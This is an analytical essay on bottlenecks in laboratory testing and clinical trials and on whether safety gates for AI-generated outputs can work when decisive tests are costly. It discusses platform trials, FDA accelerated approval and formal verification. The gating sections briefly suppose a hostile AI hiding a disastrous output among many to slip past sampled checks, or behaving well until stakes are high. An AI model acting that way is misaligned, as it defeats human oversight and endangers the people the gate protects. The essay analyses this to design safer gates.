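Much of the time a laboratory experiment takes is spent waiting. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its platform's six parts designs drugs. The company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance, and keeps veterinarians on standby. None of this makes cells or mice grow faster, and data collected within a day can't show how a drug works over months.

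### How a queue grows

The queue grows whenever candidates arrive faster than a laboratory can test them. Suppose a facility can run 100 tests a year and receives 150 candidates a year. After four years, 200 candidates are waiting and a new arrival has to wait two years. If an AI system instead raises arrivals to 1,000 a year, the wait reaches nine years by the end of the first year.

Queues also form when there is enough capacity on average, because candidates don't arrive evenly. In the simplest model, with random arrivals, variable test times and a single machine,

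average wait = *a* / (*c* × (*c* − *a*))

where *a* is the number of arrivals per year and *c* is the number of tests the machine can run per year. With a capacity of 100, the average wait is about a month for 90 arrivals a year and almost a year for 99. A laboratory that keeps its instruments busy nearly all the time therefore gets slow results, so some idle capacity is worth paying for.

A laboratory can test the most promising candidates first, instead of in order of arrival, and never reach the rest. Ranking them accurately then becomes more important, and the length of the queue less so.

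### What money can and cannot speed up

A laboratory can largely fix shortages of instruments, reagents and staff by spending more money. The A-Lab tried 355 recipes in 17 days, and a second A-Lab could try another 355 in the same time. Training a scientist takes years, but a laboratory can usually hire one who is already trained.

Automating the laboratory only partly solves patient recruitment. According to *Site-specific factors associated with clinical trial recruitment efficiency in general practice settings*, up to half of randomised trials miss their recruitment target and only a quarter recruit on time. In *Economic Evaluation of Cost and Time Required for a Platform Trial*, Park, Sharif and colleagues (2022) use the rate reported for STAMPEDE, a British trial of treatments for advanced prostate cancer, which recruited 500 patients a year from 120 hospitals, or about four per hospital.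 At that rate, a trial with 50 hospitals would take more than four years to recruit 886 patients.

Recruitment would take less than two years with 120 hospitals. Park and colleagues put the cost of setting up a hospital at about $9,400 and managing it at $5,000 a month. Setting up 70 more hospitals would cost about $660,000. The total management cost during recruitment would stay the same because each hospital would recruit for less time, but follow-up would cost another $350,000 a month. Saving two and a half years at that price is inexpensive by the standards of drug development, but it requires 70 more hospitals with suitable patients who are not already committed to other trials.

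Ethical limits are harder to remove by spending money. Doctors may randomise patients only if experts are uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called *equipoise*. Tomašev and colleagues give this as one reason clinical trials can't work like the constant experiments that software companies run on their users. A convincing AI prediction could make a trial harder to run, because doctors who believed it would be reluctant to give anyone a placebo.

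Spending more money barely speeds up biological and chemical processes. Growing a million human cells from one takes 20 doublings, or about 20 days for a cell line that doubles daily. Disease can be far slower. In the STAMPEDE trial, the final analysis of each treatment takes place only after 400 deaths in the control group. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a crop bred for drought resistance has to grow through at least one season in several climates. Plant breeders can sometimes fit in two seasons a year by growing in two places, as Norman Borlaug did with wheat in Mexico.

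Heating samples can shorten tests of how materials and medicines age. International guidelines have long called for drug companies to provide 12 months of data from samples in normal storage and six months from samples kept at 40 °C. The heated samples give misleading results if heat causes a reaction that wouldn't happen in normal storage.

| Limit | Example of its duration | Does money remove it? |
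|---|---|---|
| Instruments and reagents | 17 days for 355 recipes | Largely |
| Trained staff | Years to train, less to hire | Largely |
| Patient recruitment | Over four years for 886 patients at 50 hospitals | Partly |
| Permission to start a trial | 30 days for the FDA's review, after months of preparation | Partly |
| Cell growth | 20 days for a million cells | Hardly |
| Disease progression | 52 weeks per patient in rentosertib's Phase III trial | Hardly |
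| Ageing of a product | 12 months in normal storage | Hardly |
| Growing seasons | One or two a year | Hardly |

### Platform trials

A platform trial compares several treatments with one shared control group, and its organisers can add or drop treatments while it runs. Sharing the control group reduces the number of patients needed. Suppose a trial tests four drugs on 1,000 patients each and compares them all with 2,000 controls, for a total of 6,000 patients. Four separate trials would need about 10,700 patients to measure each drug's effect equally precisely.

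Park and colleagues simulated the cost of testing ten treatments, using STAMPEDE as their model. One platform trial cost $105 million on average, and ten separate trials typically cost 57.5% more. The platform took 1.3 years to set up, compared with 0.65 years for an ordinary two-group trial, but adding a treatment later took only three months.

They also report that the separate trials had a cumulative duration about four times as long. This figure adds up the durations of trials that run at the same time, so it means more years of work for the people running them, but not that patients wait four times as long for an answer. The cost estimates rest on a survey that only 16 of 146 experts completed, and the team included staff of Cytel, a company that designs trials.

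Sharing can even delay individual results. In *Design Considerations for a Phase II Platform Trial in Major Depressive Disorder*, Freitag, Zocholl and colleagues (2025) simulated depression trials and found that each treatment can take longer if too many are being tested at once. For example, if a platform recruits 500 patients a year and needs 443 per group, one drug and a control group fill up in 1.8 years, while four drugs and a control group take 4.4. Four separate trials run one after another would take seven years, but the first would finish recruiting after 1.8.

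If the patients in a shared control group happen to do unusually badly, every drug in the trial looks better than it is. In separate trials, a chance result in one control group would affect only the drug tested against it.

### What made RECOVERY fast

The best-known platform trial is RECOVERY, which began testing treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19 in March 2020. According to the James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform*, the team wrote the protocol in two days and recruited the first patient nine days later. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, reports that the trial had more than 1,000 participants within 15 days and 10,000 five weeks later. By June the trial had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives, and that hydroxychloroquine had no important benefit.

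The design kept the work for hospitals to a minimum. Almost any patient in hospital with COVID-19 could join, a central system assigned the treatments, and the main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days. HDR UK's *Filling in the gaps* describes how the team took most other information from existing National Health Service (NHS) records. Research nurses were already working in many hospitals, and the UK's chief medical officers urged doctors to take part.

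RECOVERY's first public grant was £2.1 million, or less than £200 for each of the roughly 11,000 patients who joined in the first three months. *How Inefficient are Clinical Trials?*, by learninghealthadam, gives about $40,000 per patient as a common estimate for trials in general. The grant understates RECOVERY's full cost because the NHS paid for the nurses, hospitals and records, but the trial would have been cheap even at several times that amount.

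RECOVERY could still have been faster. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* estimates the value of having two research nurses in every NHS hospital to raise the share of eligible patients recruited from 15% to 50%. This would have cost under £11,000 for each additional year of healthy life, well below the analysis's £20,000 threshold.

This simplicity limited what the trial could measure. Patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug. That matters little when the outcome is death but would matter a lot for pain or breathlessness. The trial also collected less information about side effects than a company testing a new molecule would need, but doctors already knew dexamethasone's main risks because it had been in use for decades.

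RECOVERY's organisers removed nearly all the delays that people had created, but much of the trial's speed came from the disease. COVID-19 supplied thousands of patients a week and an outcome within 28 days. STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial that also uses a platform design, began in 2005 and had finished evaluating eight treatments after 17 years.

### Stopping early

An *adaptive* trial changes course according to rules fixed in advance. In STAMPEDE, for example, researchers check the results for each treatment three times before the final analysis and can drop a treatment that isn't slowing the disease enough. At the first check, they drop any treatment that does no better than the control. By a rough calculation, a useless drug has a 50% chance of being dropped at that point, while a drug that cuts the rate of relapse or death by a quarter has about a 2% chance. Dropping treatments early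 means the trial needs far fewer patients and much less money, with a small risk of losing a good drug. That risk is higher for drugs that take a long time to work.

Stopping a trial early because a drug looks good needs more care. If researchers check five times and stop as soon as the result is significant at the usual 5% level, a useless drug has a 14% chance of passing at some point. Stricter thresholds at the early checks solve this, but the estimated benefit is still too high on average, because a trial is most likely to stop early when chance has made the drug look better than it is.

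### Deliberate infection

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch a disease. If 1% of a population catches typhoid each year, an ordinary trial with 100 unvaccinated people would have about one case a year. Jin and colleagues (*Lancet*, 2017) had volunteers drink typhoid bacteria, and 24 of the 31 who were unvaccinated became ill, compared with 13 of the 37 who had received a new vaccine, an efficacy of about 55%. A later trial with 20,000 children in Nepal found an efficacy of about 82%.

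The small trial correctly showed that the vaccine worked but gave a poor estimate of how well. The volunteers were healthy adults who swallowed a large dose of the pathogen, not children exposed in daily life. About 100 people are also too few to reveal rare side effects. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants to make challenge trials easier to run. These trials might speed up vaccine development considerably, but they can't be used for most diseases. Researchers can't ethically give someone lung scarring or cancer.

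### AI recruitment and simulated patients

AI can help recruit trial participants by searching medical records for suitable patients. Unlu and colleagues tested this in a randomised comparison, published in *JAMA* in 2025, with about 2,200 possible participants in each group. Staff using AI enrolled 35 patients in a heart failure trial, compared with 19 for staff working by hand. Fewer than 2% of either group joined, so finding suitable patients was only part of the problem. Tomašev and colleagues mention other obstacles that software can't easily fix, including distance from hospitals and distrust of researchers. Faster screening barely reduces certainty about the drug unless the software systematically overlooks some kinds of patient.

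Simulated control groups are riskier. A model trained on past patients predicts how the people in a trial would have done without the drug, so that fewer of them, or none, need a placebo. Suppose Insilico had used a model instead of a placebo group in its 12-week Phase IIa trial of rentosertib, and the model had predicted a loss of 60 mL of lung capacity. The real placebo group lost 20 mL, so the drug would have looked 40 mL better than it did, and adding patients wouldn't have corrected the error.

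A safer way to use the same model is to keep the randomised control group and adjust every patient's result for the model's prediction. If predictions and outcomes have a correlation of *r*, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction *r*², so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by a quarter. A bad model doesn't reduce the number, but it doesn't bias the result either. The European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind in 2022.

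### Changes to the rules in 2025 and 2026

The most discussed change in the United States is to require one large trial for a new drug instead of two. Congress has allowed the FDA to accept one, with confirmatory evidence, since 1997. In 2025 Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, announced plans to make this the normal requirement. Draft guidance followed in June 2026, according to *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development* (Eglovitch, 2026).

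Lawyers disagree about what the FDA's revised draft guidance does. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* describes it as shifting the focus from two trials to one. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance* notes that it doesn't explicitly make one trial the default, and that the acting commissioner has pointed to the agency's guidance database for its policies. It seems too early to count on a shift to one trial.

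Dropping the second trial could save a company tens of millions of dollars, and years if the trials would otherwise have run one after the other. But a useless drug with a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial has only a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. The confirmatory evidence is supposed to make up the difference, and can include results from related drugs or knowledge of how the drug works. Analysts quoted in BioSpace's *It's Official* expect the FDA to keep asking for more studies of drugs whose mechanism is unclear, which could include drugs aimed at some of the new targets that AI finds.

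Other changes aim to shorten the time before a trial starts. The FDA (2026) says that first-in-human trials can take up to two years in the United States, and in September it opened a pilot programme in which reviewers look at parts of an application as they arrive. Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials* reports that companies in Australia can give the first dose within five to six weeks, and that China offers a review in 30 working days. The FDA (2026) also estimates that companies could save 6 to 12 months by not submitting manufacturing data that the agency doesn't need yet. That would help, but it is less than a tenth of the time from the start of trials to approval.

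In April 2026 the FDA announced two cancer trials that report results to the agency as they happen. Tobolowsky and Valentine (2026), in *FDA Announces New Real-Time Clinical Trial Initiative to Expedite Development*, explain that the aim is to remove the delay as data passes from hospitals to companies to the FDA. A rule issued in September clarifies that companies may use human cells, organs-on-chips or computer models instead of animals where appropriate, but leaves the standard of evidence unchanged (FDA, 2026).

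Britain and China have also adopted new international principles for running trials. They became law in the UK on 28 April, according to MHRA's *Clinical trials for medicines*, and China's revised rules took effect on 1 September, according to Mondaq's *China Revises Good Clinical Practice Rules*. The Chinese rules call for checks in proportion to the risk, which should make it easier to run simple trials like RECOVERY.

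### Do better candidates need smaller trials?

Cory-Wright, in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, argues that laboratory experiments and clinical trials can't grow as fast as the supply of AI-generated ideas. The best reply is the point already made in Amodei's favour, that a better drug needs a smaller trial:

patients per group ≈ 16 × (σ / Δ)²

Here Δ is the average difference the drug makes and σ is the standard deviation among patients. The factor of 16 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Because Δ is squared, doubling the effect cuts both the number of patients and the time to recruit them to a quarter.

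The table shows how this affects the length of a trial. It assumes a year of treatment, 50 hospitals recruiting at STAMPEDE's rate, and the setup time that Park and colleagues estimated for a two-group trial.

| Effect (Δ / σ) | Patients | Setup | Recruitment | Treatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 784 | 8 months | 45 months | 12 months | 65 months |
| 0.4 | 196 | 8 months | 11 months | 12 months | 31 months |
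| 0.8 | 50 | 8 months | 3 months | 12 months | 23 months |

Doubling the effect from 0.2 to 0.4 saves almost three years, which strongly supports the reply. Doubling it again saves only eight months, because recruitment is no longer the main delay. If the treatment period were one month instead of twelve, the last trial would take a year in total, the figure Amodei suggested. So he could be right about very good drugs for diseases that respond quickly.

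Tomašev and colleagues worry that as AI produces treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, those patients will be harder to find. By the same formula, though, limiting a trial to the patients a drug helps can make it easier to run. Suppose that a drug works in only a quarter of patients and does nothing for the rest. Its average effect across everyone is a quarter as large, so a trial open to all needs 16 times as many people, perhaps 800 instead of 50. Finding 50 suitable patients means screening about 200, which is still far easier than enrolling 800. This works only if doctors can reliably tell who will respond.

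A larger effect doesn't reduce the number of people needed to test safety, however. About 3,000 people have to take a drug to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. For drugs meant for long-term treatment of diseases that aren't life-threatening, international guidelines have recommended since 1994 that about 1,500 people take the drug before approval, including 100 for a year.

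About 30% of patients taking zasocitinib ended up with clear skin. Even if 5% of patients on a placebo did too, fewer than 40 patients per group would have been enough to detect the difference, but Takeda's two Phase III trials had 1,801 patients in total.

The formula also requires an estimate of the effect's size before anyone has measured it. If a company plans for an effect twice as large as the real one, its chance of success falls from 80% to 29%. This mistake is easy to make with candidates that scored highest in a large screen, because top scores are usually exaggerated.

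A trial often has to measure how much a new drug improves on an existing one. Suppose the standard treatment has an effect of 0.4 and a new drug has an effect of 0.5. Testing the new drug against a placebo takes 64 patients per group, but testing it against the standard treatment takes 1,600. Each good drug that AI helps to discover will therefore make the next one for the same disease harder to test.

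## Whether a gate can still work when the decisive test is expensive

Better trials and better candidates ease the shortage of decisive tests, but AI systems can still propose far more candidates than anyone can test. This leads to an argument against output gating:

1. A gate protects people only if every output it releases has passed an adequate check.
2. For some outputs, only an experiment is an adequate check.
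3. Experiments can't keep pace with the outputs.
4. So the gate must either block most of these outputs or release some of them unchecked.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it weakens the case for gating less than it seems to. Suppose a facility can test 100 drug candidates a year and an AI system proposes 1,000. A gate that blocks the other 900 is as safe as one with no backlog, but it is less useful. If 2% of candidates work, the gate blocks about 18 that would have worked, and some patients will go without a drug that could have helped them. Those patients are still no worse off than if nobody had proposed the candidates.

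The danger is that people won't keep the gate closed. After five years the backlog contains about 90 working candidates, and the company that paid for the AI system, the patients and the investors all have reasons to want them released. A competitor without a gate may already be selling something similar. The operator can give in to this pressure without abolishing the gate, by starting to accept a substitute test as adequate. The gate will then appear to work as before while releasing outputs that nobody has properly checked.

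### Does every output need its own check?

Premise 1 is too strong for outputs that can each do only a little harm. If an inspector tests 300 of 10,000 outputs at random and finds no harmful ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the 10,000 are harmful. That may be good enough for a batch of paint recipes.

But fewer than 1% of 10,000 outputs could still include dozens of harmful ones. And if a hostile system has hidden one disastrous output among the 10,000, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. Premise 1 therefore holds where one bad release would be intolerable, and gates for untrusted AI are mainly meant for that case.

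### Safety can be a narrower question than usefulness

Whether premise 2 is true depends on what the check has to establish. A company wants to know whether a candidate works, while a safety gate may only need to check that it does no serious harm. For example, a laboratory deciding whether a new battery material is safe to handle has to find out whether it is poisonous or catches fire. Whoever wants to sell it can test how many times it recharges.

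In medicine, the narrower question of whether a drug is safe can cost more to answer than whether it works, because detecting a rare side effect takes far more patients than detecting a large benefit. The two questions also overlap, since a drug that is safe in itself but doesn't work can harm someone who takes it instead of an effective one.

The dispute over formal verification is largely about how narrow the question can be. In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that mathematical proofs won't provide strong guarantees against the main AI threats any time soon, because proofs deal with symbols rather than the physical world, where those threats arise. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software was free of certain internal faults. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk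 of failure in Mars missions, and the tool didn't address the other 80%.

Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do to a person is to simulate the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a cell chosen for its simplicity, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson adds that even a valid proof about a DNA synthesis machine would describe a design, so someone would still have to take the machine apart to confirm that it matched.

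Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had never proposed to work out from physics which DNA is safe. In their scheme, a biosafety board draws up a list of approved sequences, and the machine provably makes nothing else. Checking a sequence against the list requires no biology. One of Omohundro's co-authors on the guaranteed-safe framework suggests a somewhat broader check, which determines only whether any of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. This check is deliberately overcautious and would also block some useful gene therapies.

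These replies answer the point about simulating a body, because both checks are much easier than predicting what the virus would do to a patient. But Dickson was criticizing a position that people had actually taken. Tegmark and Omohundro had written about making sure that an AI system never invents bioweapons, which is a much broader promise than making a machine stick to a list. The point about inspecting the machine also still stands.

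A list also seriously limits discovery, because the board can approve only sequences that someone already has evidence about, and a discovery system is meant to find new ones. Each addition to the list needs its own evidence, which may have to come from experiments. The list keeps people safe by blocking nearly everything new, so using one means accepting the argument's conclusion and choosing safety over discovery.

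An overcautious check can still be worth using if it lets enough working candidates through. Suppose 1,000 candidates include 20 that work and five others that are dangerous, and a cheap check blocks all five along with 60% of everything else. Eight working candidates get through and no dangerous ones do. If the check blocked 99% of everything else, it would be just as safe but would usually let no working candidates through.

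Supporters of the framework also argue that an inexact world model can support a guarantee. If a reactor's problems start at 80 °C, a model showing that it will stay below 50 °C is enough, even if the model doesn't predict the exact temperature. Critics doubt that anyone will find limits for complicated systems that are both true and tight enough to be useful. For a new drug, the true limits might range from harmless to lethal, and a gate relying on them would have to block the drug. The co-author who defends the framework concedes that it suits fields with a solid scientific understanding, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and isn't a promising way to make chatbots safe.

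### One set of experiments for many outputs

Premise 3 assumes that each output needs its own experiment. If experiments validate a world model instead, the gate can check any number of outputs against that model by calculation.

Suppose an experiment costs $50,000 and validating a model takes 1,000 of them, or $50 million. If an AI system then produces 100,000 outputs, testing them all experimentally would cost $5 billion. Checking them against the model would cost about $50 million in total, or $500 each, including validation, if the calculations cost almost nothing.

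Aviation already works somewhat like this. In 2015 researchers formally verified part of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision in the air. Their model of how aircraft move covers a huge number of possible encounters, so engineers don't have to flight-test each one. But the model assumes that the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults, so the proof doesn't cover a plane whose controls jam.

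Outputs outside the validated range need new experiments, which soon make up most of the cost. If 10% of the 100,000 outputs fall outside it, testing them costs another $500 million, and the saving shrinks from a hundredfold to about ninefold. At 100 tests a year, one facility would need ten years to validate the model and another hundred to test those outputs. Fewer tests are needed if the outputs outside the range resemble one another, because a few tests can then extend the range to cover many of them. Rewarding the AI system for novelty increases the number of tests, because it pushes more outputs out of range.

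The gate also has to detect when an output is out of range. This is difficult with molecules because a small change in structure sometimes changes the effect completely. The framework's designers would add a monitor that compares what happens after release with what the model predicted, and switches to a cautious backup if the two diverge. The monitor is useful if the divergence appears before the damage and a backup is available. An electrical grid can meet both conditions, but there is no backup for a patient who has already swallowed a drug.

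Even within a model's validated range, the number of validation experiments limits how much it can be trusted. If it predicted all 1,000 experiments correctly, one can be 95% confident that it is wrong about no more than 0.3% of similar outputs, which could still mean 300 mistakes among 100,000. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each mistake can do, so a model accurate enough for approving paint may not be accurate enough for drugs.

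### The experiment may need a gate of its own

A drug trial already releases the drug to a small group of people, and it can do them serious harm. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers received TGN1412, an antibody meant for leukaemia and autoimmune disease, in its first trial in people. The dose was one five-hundredth of a dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. All six survived, but they had a severe immune reaction and organ failure, and needed intensive care. The doctors had started the infusions about ten minutes apart, but the first symptoms took around an hour to appear, so all six had received the drug before its effects were visible.

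Late trials can go wrong too. Merck and Daiichi Sankyo's lung cancer drug ifinatamab deruxtecan shrank tumours in 48% of patients in a Phase II trial. According to BioSpace's *Merck, Daiichi Sankyo retract accelerated approval request for lung cancer ADC*, the FDA stopped the Phase III programme in December 2025 after a higher than expected rate of fatal lung disease, then let it resume in January. In September 2026 the companies withdrew a request for early approval because the agency found their data insufficient. The FDA acted as a gate first for the experiment and then for the drug.

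When the check on an experiment is another experiment, people avoid an endless series of checks by starting with experiments that can do very little harm, such as tests on cells. Each step gives some evidence that the next is acceptable. The same caution can apply within a trial. If the London doctors had waited a day after the first infusion, one person would have become ill instead of six.

A gate can't rely on a decisive test when even the smallest informative experiment is dangerous. An organism that reproduces may escape from a field trial, and nobody can call it back. Testing whether it would spread in the wild means taking the risk that the gate exists to prevent. For such outputs, a larger testing budget doesn't help, and the gate has to rely on indirect evidence or keep them blocked.

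### Releasing, withholding or testing

Whether to test an output at all depends on how likely it is to work and how much is at stake. Suppose that a working output brings a benefit of 100, a failing one does harm of 50, and the chance that it works is *p*. If the test makes no errors, the three options have these expected values:

release untested = 100 × *p* − 50 × (1 − *p*)

withhold = 0

test, then release if it passes = 100 × *p* − cost of the test

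| Chance of working | Release untested | Withhold | Test, before its cost | Most the test is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −48.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | −35 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 33.3% | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 60% | 40 | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| 90% | 85 | 0 | 90 | 5 |

At 10%, releasing the output untested is worse than withholding it, so a test is worth up to 10. At 60%, releasing it untested is already worth 40, and a test is worth at most 20. A test is worth the most at 33.3%, where releasing and withholding are equally good.

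Some of the pressure on gates will come from AI systems getting better, because each test then prevents fewer failures and looks more like a waste of money. At 90%, in the last row, any test that costs more than 5 is a bad investment by this arithmetic, even though one output in ten does harm.

The arithmetic also depends on knowing *p*. If a company believes an output has a 60% chance of working and the real figure is 10%, the company expects to gain 40 by releasing it but loses 35 on average. A gate for an untrusted system can't rely on the system's own estimate of *p*. The system's track record is better evidence, unless the system is hostile and behaves well until the stakes are high.

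If a failure does harm of 5,000 instead of 50, untested release at 60% is worth −1,940, which rules it out. A test is still worth at most 60, because the operator can avoid the harm for free by withholding the output. If the decisive test costs more than the output's expected benefit, the sensible choice is to withhold the output without testing it.

A test's errors also matter much more when the harm is large. If the test wrongly passes 5% of failing outputs, the value of testing at 60% falls only from 60 to 59 when the harm is 50. When the harm is 5,000, it falls to −40, so testing and releasing whatever passes is worse than withholding everything. The test would be worth running only if it passed fewer than 3% of failing outputs. This supports Dickson's point that a modest guarantee isn't much use against a catastrophe.

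So far the test has taken no time. Suppose instead that the benefit of 100 and the harm of 50 both build up evenly over ten years, and that the test takes four. A working output that has to wait for the test brings a benefit of only 60. There is now a fourth option, which is to release the output at once, run the test anyway, and withdraw the output if it fails. Leaving out the cost of the test, the options compare like this:

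| Policy | Chance of working 60% | Chance of working 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Release and never test | 40 | −35 |
| Test for four years, then release if it passes | 36 | 6 |
| Release now, withdraw failures after four years | 52 | −8 |
| Release now, withdraw failures after eight years | 44 | −26 |

Waiting for the test is now the worst of the four policies for a promising output, even if the test is free. The best is to release the output first and withdraw it promptly if it fails, as long as the harm builds up gradually and stops when the output is withdrawn. Waiting is still better for an unpromising output.

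### Accelerated approval as a provisional release

The FDA has run a scheme of this kind since 1992, when it introduced accelerated approval in response to the AIDS epidemic. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* (Beakes-Read, Neisser and colleagues, 2022) explains that the FDA can approve a drug for a serious or life-threatening condition based on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The drug's maker usually has to run a confirmatory trial to show that patients benefit. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If the trial fails, or the company delays it unreasonably, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

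Most accelerated approvals are now for cancer drugs, and the evidence behind them is often thin. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) covers 133 cancer approvals that the FDA later converted to regular approval or withdrew. The main trial for each typically had 130 patients, and 68% of these trials had no control group.

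Two other studies tracked cancer drugs after approval. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) includes only drugs approved based on trials without a control group. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports on a *JAMA* study of approvals from 2013 to 2017, which all had at least five years for their confirmatory trials.

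| Source | Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beakes-Read and colleagues | 278, all diseases, 1992–2021 | 50% | 12% | 38% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 167, cancer, 1992–2022 | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| Du and colleagues | 161, cancer, no control group, 1992–2025 | 44% | 14% | 42% |
| AACR | 46, cancer, 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |

The columns vary mainly because recent approvals haven't had time to reach an outcome. Among approvals that have reached one, the share withdrawn is much more consistent, between 19% and 26%. That looks like a respectable record for a gate based on a substitute test.

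Conversion doesn't always mean that patients benefited, though. In the *JAMA* study, the FDA had converted 63% of the approvals, but OncLive reports that only 43% of the drugs had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, meaning longer survival or better quality of life. Of the 69 conversions for which Du and colleagues had details, 15 relied on more data from a trial without a control group. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, a study of 38 drugs approved from 2012 to 2017, found that for 23 of them every confirmatory trial again used a surrogate endpoint, a substitute for clinical benefit, as its main measure.

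According to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, drugs that lengthened patients' lives typically got regular approval after 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for the others. A long wait for confirmation is therefore a mild warning sign.

### How long withdrawals take

Beakes-Read and colleagues, who work for the drug company Amgen, argue that the programme is working well and that withdrawals have become much faster. The median time to withdrawal was 10.4 years for drugs approved in the programme's first decade, 9.7 years for those approved in the second and 3.5 years for those approved in the third.

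Part of that improvement appears only because the study ended in December 2021. A drug approved in 2015 could be counted among the withdrawals only if it was withdrawn in less than seven years. Of the 167 approvals in the third decade, 102 were still undecided, and any failures among them will raise the median. Some of the improvement is probably real, since the FDA had begun to hold public meetings about drugs whose trials had failed, and several companies withdrew theirs as a result. Using data up to August 2025, Du and colleagues found an average of 5.0 years, with a range of 1.3 to 10.1, for cancer drugs approved without a control group.

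A recent case took longer than average. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that the FDA withdrew the drug's approval for these patients on 30 September 2026, after a trial failed to show that patients lived longer. Doctors had been able to prescribe Zepzelca for that use since June 2020. It remains approved as a maintenance treatment in combination with Tecentriq.

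Incentives explain much of the delay. A company that can't sell its drug until a trial is finished has a strong reason to hurry. After an accelerated approval, the company is already selling the drug, and the trial can only cost it money or get the drug withdrawn. Patients also have less reason to join a trial and risk getting a placebo or an older treatment when their doctor can prescribe the new drug. Of the 23 withdrawals that Du and colleagues studied, 16 followed trials that failed to confirm a benefit, but in two the company couldn't recruit enough patients and in three it never supplied the required data. Another 18 drugs were still on sale after their trials had missed the deadline. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) finds similar delays in the studies that the FDA orders for other drugs and for medical devices.

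One remedy is to start the confirmatory trial before approval. Tibau and colleagues found that failed drugs left the market after a median of 3.8 years if the trial was already under way at approval, and 7.3 years if it wasn't. These figures come from only 31 withdrawals, and companies that start trials early may differ in other ways, but it is plausible that starting early helps, because recruitment is easier while the trial is the main way to get the drug.

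Congress wrote this remedy into law in late 2022. AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process* explains that forcing a company to withdraw a drug had been so slow that the FDA usually tried persuasion instead. The agency can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. It can also use a faster withdrawal procedure, for which AgencyIQ's *Accelerated Removal* lists four grounds: the company doesn't pursue the trial diligently, the trial fails to verify the benefit, other evidence shows the drug to be unsafe or ineffective, or the company promotes the drug with false or misleading material. According to RAPS, the drug's label must also describe any uncertainty about its benefits.

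The faster procedure is still slow. FDA Law Blog's *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* describes its use against Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug. In September 2022, outside advisers voted 14 to 2 that Pepaxto's benefits didn't outweigh its risks for the patients it was meant for. The procedure entitles the company to notice, a meeting and a written appeal, and the FDA issued its final decision in February 2024, 17 months after the vote.

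The earlier example shows roughly how much these delays matter. If 43% of provisionally released drugs work, as in the *JAMA* study, and the other assumptions stay the same, testing for four years before release is worth about 26. Releasing first is worth about 32 if failures leave the market after four years, but only 14.5 if they stay for all ten. The two policies are worth the same when failures stay for about six years. Patients would have been better off waiting with withdrawal times like those of the 1990s, but early release is slightly better with recent ones. The ratio of benefit to harm differs from drug to drug, so six years is only a rough figure, but the time it takes to withdraw a failure can determine whether provisional release is a good idea.

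Provisional release also only works if someone can withdraw the output. The FDA can withdraw a drug because patients need a continuous supply, which a company makes and doctors prescribe. Many things that an AI system might produce can't be withdrawn. Once a recipe for a dangerous material is public, or a modified organism has begun to breed in the wild, the harm continues even if someone discovers the mistake quickly. Such an output has to pass its test before release.
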